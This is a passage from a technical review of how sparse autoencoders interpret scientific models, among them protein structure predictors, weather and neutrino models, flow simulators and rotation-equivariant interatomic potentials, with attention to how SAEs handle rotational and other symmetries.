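Real galaxy images differ, so an SAE could in principle memorise the stored orientation of each training image, but that wouldn't help with new images. This may be one reason reconstructions are worse on real data. Memorising orientations would harm the latents less, because "triangle" can still have the same coefficient in every case, which fits with the good probes and poor reconstructions.

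Erdogan and Lucic attribute the lower scores in the toy model's robustness test to canonical directions that were less perpendicular to one another, which implies that each feature kept one orientation throughout a run. If so, the test didn't cover the harder case, in which the same feature has different canonical orientations in different images. Storing each shape image at a random angle and retraining the SAEs would test this case. Another remedy would be to let the SAE learn its own standard orientation, by comparing its output with every rotation of the canonical activation and counting only the smallest error. In the triangle example, an SAE that always output (0, 1) would then have zero error, whichever way the images were stored.

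## Models of molecules, proteins and physical systems

The arbitrary orientation of a stored image can spoil the training of an Equivariant SAE. This problem hardly arises in most SAE work on molecules and proteins, because the networks studied take sequences or text as input, and a protein's amino acid sequence is the same whichever way the protein faces. Networks that take atomic coordinates as input must handle rotation, and some do so exactly.

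### Protein structure prediction

ESMFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape in stages. A language model called ESM-2 reads the amino-acid sequence, a "folding trunk" of 48 blocks processes the result, and a structure module produces coordinates. If the trunk runs again, it receives the predicted structure only as distances between residues (the amino acids in the chain). Rotation doesn't change these distances, so the trunk's activations are rotation-invariant by design, and an SAE trained on them doesn't need to handle rotation.

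In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) trained SAEs on ESMFold's language model, before the trunk. They tested whether ESMFold could still fold 17 proteins from the reconstructions. ESMFold normally takes information from every layer of the language model, so they removed all of it except that from layer 36, the layer their SAE reconstructed. The predicted structures then differed from the experimental ones by an average of 2.9 ångströms with the original activations, 3.2 with the SAE's reconstructions, and 15.1 when ESMFold received nothing from the language model.

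ESMFold's average accuracy was similar with and without the SAE, but some of its predicted structures changed. The two predictions for each protein differed by 3.1 ångströms on average, about as much as either differed from the experimental structure.

Parsan and colleagues also steered a latent related to hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water. In the protein myoglobin, this increased the surface area exposed to water by 31.5%. The surface also changed when they gave ESMFold the correct sequence and altered only layer 36, so the effect didn't depend on swapping amino acids. They acknowledge that a linear probe might have worked as well. Surface area is invariant under rotation, so this experiment doesn't show how the network represents direction.

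Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, trained TopK SAEs at five depths in the trunk. The trunk keeps one activation for each residue and another for each pair of residues. With 16 active latents, the SAEs for single residues explained 86% to 90% of the variance.

Adding the trunk's SAE code to a classifier that already had ESM-2's final activations raised the AUC for detecting whether two residues touch by 0.318. The AUC for detecting whether two neighbouring strands run in the same or opposite directions rose by 0.086. With the trunk's code shuffled between examples, the score moved by only about 0.010. The language model already supplied most properties of single residues, so the trunk mainly adds relations between residues. This comparison does not test whether the trunk's SAE code shows these relations better than its original activations do.

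### One code for residues and pairs

A chain of 300 residues has 90,000 ordered pairs, which makes a separate code for every pair unwieldy. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, avoid this in a study of Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together. They summarise each token's role in the table of pairs, combine the summary with the token's own activation, and encode both into one sparse code $h_i$. The activation for a pair is then

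$$\hat z_{ij} = D_{\text{row}}\,h_i + D_{\text{col}}\,h_j + b .$$

This saves a great deal of space, but the sum limits what the decoder can express. For any four tokens,

$$\hat z_{12} + \hat z_{34} = \hat z_{14} + \hat z_{32} .$$

Suppose residue 1 touches 2 and residue 3 touches 4, but 1 doesn't touch 4 and 3 doesn't touch 2. If contact counts as 1 and no contact as 0, the values for the two touching pairs should add up to 2 and the values for the other two pairs to 0. The decoder always makes these two sums equal, so the best it can do is 0.5 for all four pairs. It can represent that a residue has many contacts, but not which residues it touches. Liu and colleagues' dictionaries for pairs don't have this restriction.

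The summaries come from a singular value decomposition, which has a sign symmetry unrelated to rotation. Flipping the signs of both a left singular vector and its paired right singular vector leaves the table unchanged. Unless a convention fixes the signs, the same role could appear as 0.3 in one protein and −0.3 in another, and a ReLU latent would respond to only one of them.

At the better of two layers, single latents detected 29.1% of the annotated concepts with an F1 of at least 0.5, compared with 0.8% for neurons in a 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. The baseline is a different network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the SAE and how much from Boltz-2. A regression on 291 of the 16,384 latents explained 53% of the variance in Boltz-2's estimates of how strongly molecules bind. Many of the most influential latents were active on the small molecules,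 which had few annotations, so Migliorini and colleagues couldn't say what those latents represented.

### Molecules as text, weather and neutrinos

Other scientific models have different symmetries, most of them only approximate. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) applies SAEs to transformers that read molecules as text, and reports latents selective for functional groups, the small groups of atoms that give molecules their chemical behaviour. Text has no orientation in space, but the same molecule can be written in several ways, such as "CCO" and "OCC" for ethanol. An ordinary transformer doesn't guarantee the same activations for both, so a latent for alcohols should be tested on both.

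*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies a TopK SAE to GraphCast, which predicts weather on a network of points around the globe. The SAE uses the same dictionary at every point, so each latent's activations form a map, and a single latent could stay active on a storm as it moves. Moving the atmosphere around the Earth isn't an exact symmetry, though, because the mountains and coasts don't move with it.

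Ioannou-Nikolaides and Bonnet-Guerrini (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders for a neutrino foundation model*, study PolarBERT, a transformer trained on data from the IceCube neutrino detector and fine-tuned to predict the direction particles came from. Direction is equivariant under rotation, but the detector's sensors have fixed positions, so a rotated event is generally not one the detector could record. They report latents for a range of physical concepts, but this doesn't show that the latents for different directions are rotated copies of each other.

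### Steering a flow in phase

A system can also have a symmetry in time. When a fluid flows past a cylinder, vortices can break away at regular intervals. The flow looks the same after each period, so moving forwards in time is like turning around a circle. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (Hu, Glatt and Liu, 2026) studies MeshGraphNet, a network that imitates a slower simulation of such a flow. These networks can predict the vortices correctly but get their timing wrong.

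Neither MeshGraphNet nor the SAE is designed to represent the position in the cycle as an angle. Hu and colleagues added this structure after training:

1. Average each latent over the whole flow, and look for pairs that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a period apart, like a sine and a cosine.
2. Subtract each latent's average over time and describe what remains with eight spatial patterns, whose strengths vary over time.
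3. Rotate the matching strengths of the two latents together. A shift of a third of a period is a rotation by 120 degrees, which turns (1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.87).
4. Decode the result, and adjust the angles so that the predicted velocities match the target.

Their target was the network's own prediction shifted by eight frames, about a third of a period. They made the same rotations with principal components and with the original activations, and also tried the usual ways of steering single latents:

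| Edit | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Rotate pairs of SAE latents | 26.1% |
| Rotate pairs of principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotate pairs of original coordinates | 4.1% |
| Add a constant to single latents | 0.0% |
| Multiply single latents by a constant | −118.6% |
| Hold single latents at a constant value | −494.1% |

Holding an oscillating latent at a constant value was bound to fail. The result for multiplication is odder, because multiplying by 1 would have changed nothing and scored 0%. The optimisation didn't find even that solution, so the −118.6% isn't a fair measure of what multiplication can do.

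The SAE's advantage over principal components held in all 15 settings that Hu and colleagues tried, but sparsity may not be the reason. On average, about 127 of the 1,024 latents were active at each point, nearly as many as the activation's 128 dimensions. The SAE also has about 524,000 possible pairs of latents, compared with about 8,100 pairs of principal components. Testing a random dictionary of the same width would show whether having more pairs to choose from is enough to explain the advantage.

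Even the best result had a normalised error of 0.993, only slightly better than predicting zero everywhere, which scores 1. Hu and colleagues also chose the settings on the same simulation they used for the final test, and they covered only one flow and one shift. The experiment is still a useful example of steering that respects a symmetry, because it moves two latents together around a cycle instead of raising or lowering one.

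### Sparse autoencoders built as neural operators

A neural operator is a network that turns one function into another, such as today's temperature field into tomorrow's, and can work on grids of different resolutions. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, built an SAE this way. Each concept has a map of where it occurs, instead of a single coefficient:

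$$\hat x = \sum_c D_c * z_c .$$

Here $z_c$ is the map for concept $c$, $D_c$ is its pattern, and $*$ is convolution, which places a copy of the pattern wherever the map is active. The encoder keeps the concepts whose maps are strongest overall, then keeps only the strongest positions within each map.

The design enforces translation symmetry. If an image shifts to the right, every map shifts with it but keeps the same overall strength, so the encoder selects the same concepts. This is exact on a grid whose edges wrap around and approximate otherwise. As a handwritten digit moved across a series of images, the operator SAE mostly kept the same concepts while their maps moved, whereas an ordinary SAE kept switching latents. The operator SAE had learned this from separate images, without information about their order.

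An operator SAE trained on images of 28 by 28 pixels also worked at higher resolutions. Tolooshams and colleagues report that it needs about a tenth as many concepts as an ordinary SAE for the same accuracy, but each concept comes with a whole map of coefficients, so counting concepts understates the size of the code. The operator SAE also takes more computation and memory and, like other convolutional designs, doesn't handle rotation. The experiments applied the method directly to images and artificial signals, and its use on the activations of a scientific model has only been proposed.

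### Networks with scalars, vectors and tensors

Models of atomic forces need the atoms' coordinates to predict the energy of the whole system and the force on each atom. If the atoms rotate together, the energy should stay the same and the forces should rotate with them.

Most early networks with this symmetry used only scalars, such as distances. *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) introduced NequIP, a network in which atoms also exchange vectors and higher tensors. NequIP outperformed existing models with up to 1,000 times less training data. MACE, which is now widely used, also works this way. In these networks, each atom's activation can contain scalars, vectors of three numbers and second-order tensors of five numbers, which are the irreducible representations described earlier. A vector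 might point towards the more crowded side of an atom, while a tensor might record that the atom's neighbours lie along a line.

NequIP and MACE are strictly equivariant, so researchers know $\rho(g)$ exactly. Some other models of atomic forces are not strictly equivariant. In *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2026) compared four models of atomic forces that cover a wide range of materials by measuring how well a linear map could predict one model's activations from another's. They did not use SAEs.

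| Model | How it handles rotation | Numbers per atom |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0b3 | Equivariant by design | 144 |
| UMA-S-1P1 | Equivariant by design | 128 |
| DPA-3.1 | Invariant by design | 240 |
| PET-MAD | Learned from rotated training data | 512 |

The average error in predicting one model's activations from another's was 0.66, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is close to complete failure. This leaves roughly 44% of the variance unexplained (0.66 squared). Even between versions of MACE trained on different data, the average error was 0.31, so an SAE trained on one model probably wouldn't transfer to another without retraining. PET-MAD's activations predicted those of the other models best, although its architecture doesn't guarantee equivariance. PET-MAD also has the most numbers per atom, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

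### What is lost by reading only scalars

The easiest way to train an SAE on MACE would be to use only its scalar features. The latents would automatically be invariant, but the SAE couldn't represent which way anything points.

An SAE trained only on scalars could also miss invariant facts that the network stores in its vectors, such as the angle between two bonds. In carbon dioxide, two equally long bonds point in opposite directions from the central atom, so vectors along them cancel, but in a bent molecule they don't. Bond lengths alone can't distinguish these two shapes. How much the SAE loses therefore depends on how much of this information earlier layers have already turned into scalars.

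Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, measured this with linear probes, again without an SAE. He used 2,000 small molecules and probed MACE's scalars and the lengths of its vectors separately:

| Property | Variance explained by scalars | Variance explained by vector lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Dipole moment (how unevenly charge is spread) | 38% | 59% |
| Gap between two electron energy levels | 76% | 34% |

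An SAE that read only the scalars would therefore start with much less accessible information about the dipole moment. The vectors may contain more than the table shows, since their lengths leave out the angles between them. But Steier didn't find this pattern in ViSNet, another network with scalar and vector channels.

Earlier work by Lee, Galkin and Miret suggests that some vectors may matter less. In *Deconstructing equivariant representations in molecular systems* (2024) and a related presentation, they plotted the scalars, vectors and tensors of a small equivariant network separately. The scalars dominated, while the vectors and some of the tensors looked disorganised. Removing the vectors and second-order tensors from one version lowered its error from 0.73 to 0.52 electronvolts. Some vector and tensor channels in a pretrained MACE model also looked disorganised.

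Plots of the vectors' raw components can mislead, because two copies of one molecule land in different places if they face different ways. Steier's vector lengths don't depend on orientation, so his results are better evidence about whether the vectors contain useful information.

### Vector components are not separate features

Giving an ordinary SAE all the components would keep the directions, but the code would depend on how the molecule happened to be oriented. Suppose one vector has length one, and six latents point both ways along the three axes:

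| Vector | Active latents | L1 penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | Squared error if only one latent can be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 50% |
| (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 3 | 1.73 | 67% |

All three rows could describe the same atom in the same molecule. Rotating the molecule changes the number of active latents, the penalty and the error, which encourages the tiling described earlier.

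Routine preprocessing can cause a similar problem. Subtracting the average activation is harmless for scalars, but it breaks the symmetry for vectors unless their average is zero, the only vector that stays the same under every rotation. The average won't be zero if many molecules in a dataset are stored facing the same way. Dividing each vector component by its own standard deviation also breaks the symmetry.

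A suitable SAE would combine whole vectors. If $v_c$ is the vector in channel $c$, latent $j$ could be

$$u_j = \sum_c w_{jc}\,v_c, \qquad \hat v_c = \sum_j d_{cj}\,u_j ,$$

where the encoder keeps only the longest $u_j$. Each $w_{jc}$ and $d_{cj}$ is a single number that multiplies all three components equally. As with the blocks described earlier, selecting by length keeps the same latents active when the molecule rotates. For 128 vector channels, each latent needs 128 decoder weights instead of 384. Scalars could keep ordinary latents, and tensors could have groups of five components. Unlike the Equivariant SAE, this design needs neither a canonical orientation nor knowledge of how far the input has turned.

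### No direct test found

Searches up to December 2026 found no SAE, either of this design or an ordinary one, trained on the activations of a strictly equivariant network. Parsan and colleagues propose connecting SAEs with equivariant representations as future work. In a related paper, *Robust and Interpretable Adaptation of Equivariant Materials Foundation Models via Sparsity-Promoting Fine-Tuning*, Cho, Yi and colleagues (2026) adapt MACE to new materials by changing as little as 0.5% of its parameters while preserving equivariance. The sparsity is in the weight changes, so the method doesn't produce a dictionary of features.

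A direct test would need an untrained MACE as a control. MACE's architecture makes it equivariant even with random weights, so an SAE of the kind described above would have perfectly equivariant latents before MACE had learned any chemistry.
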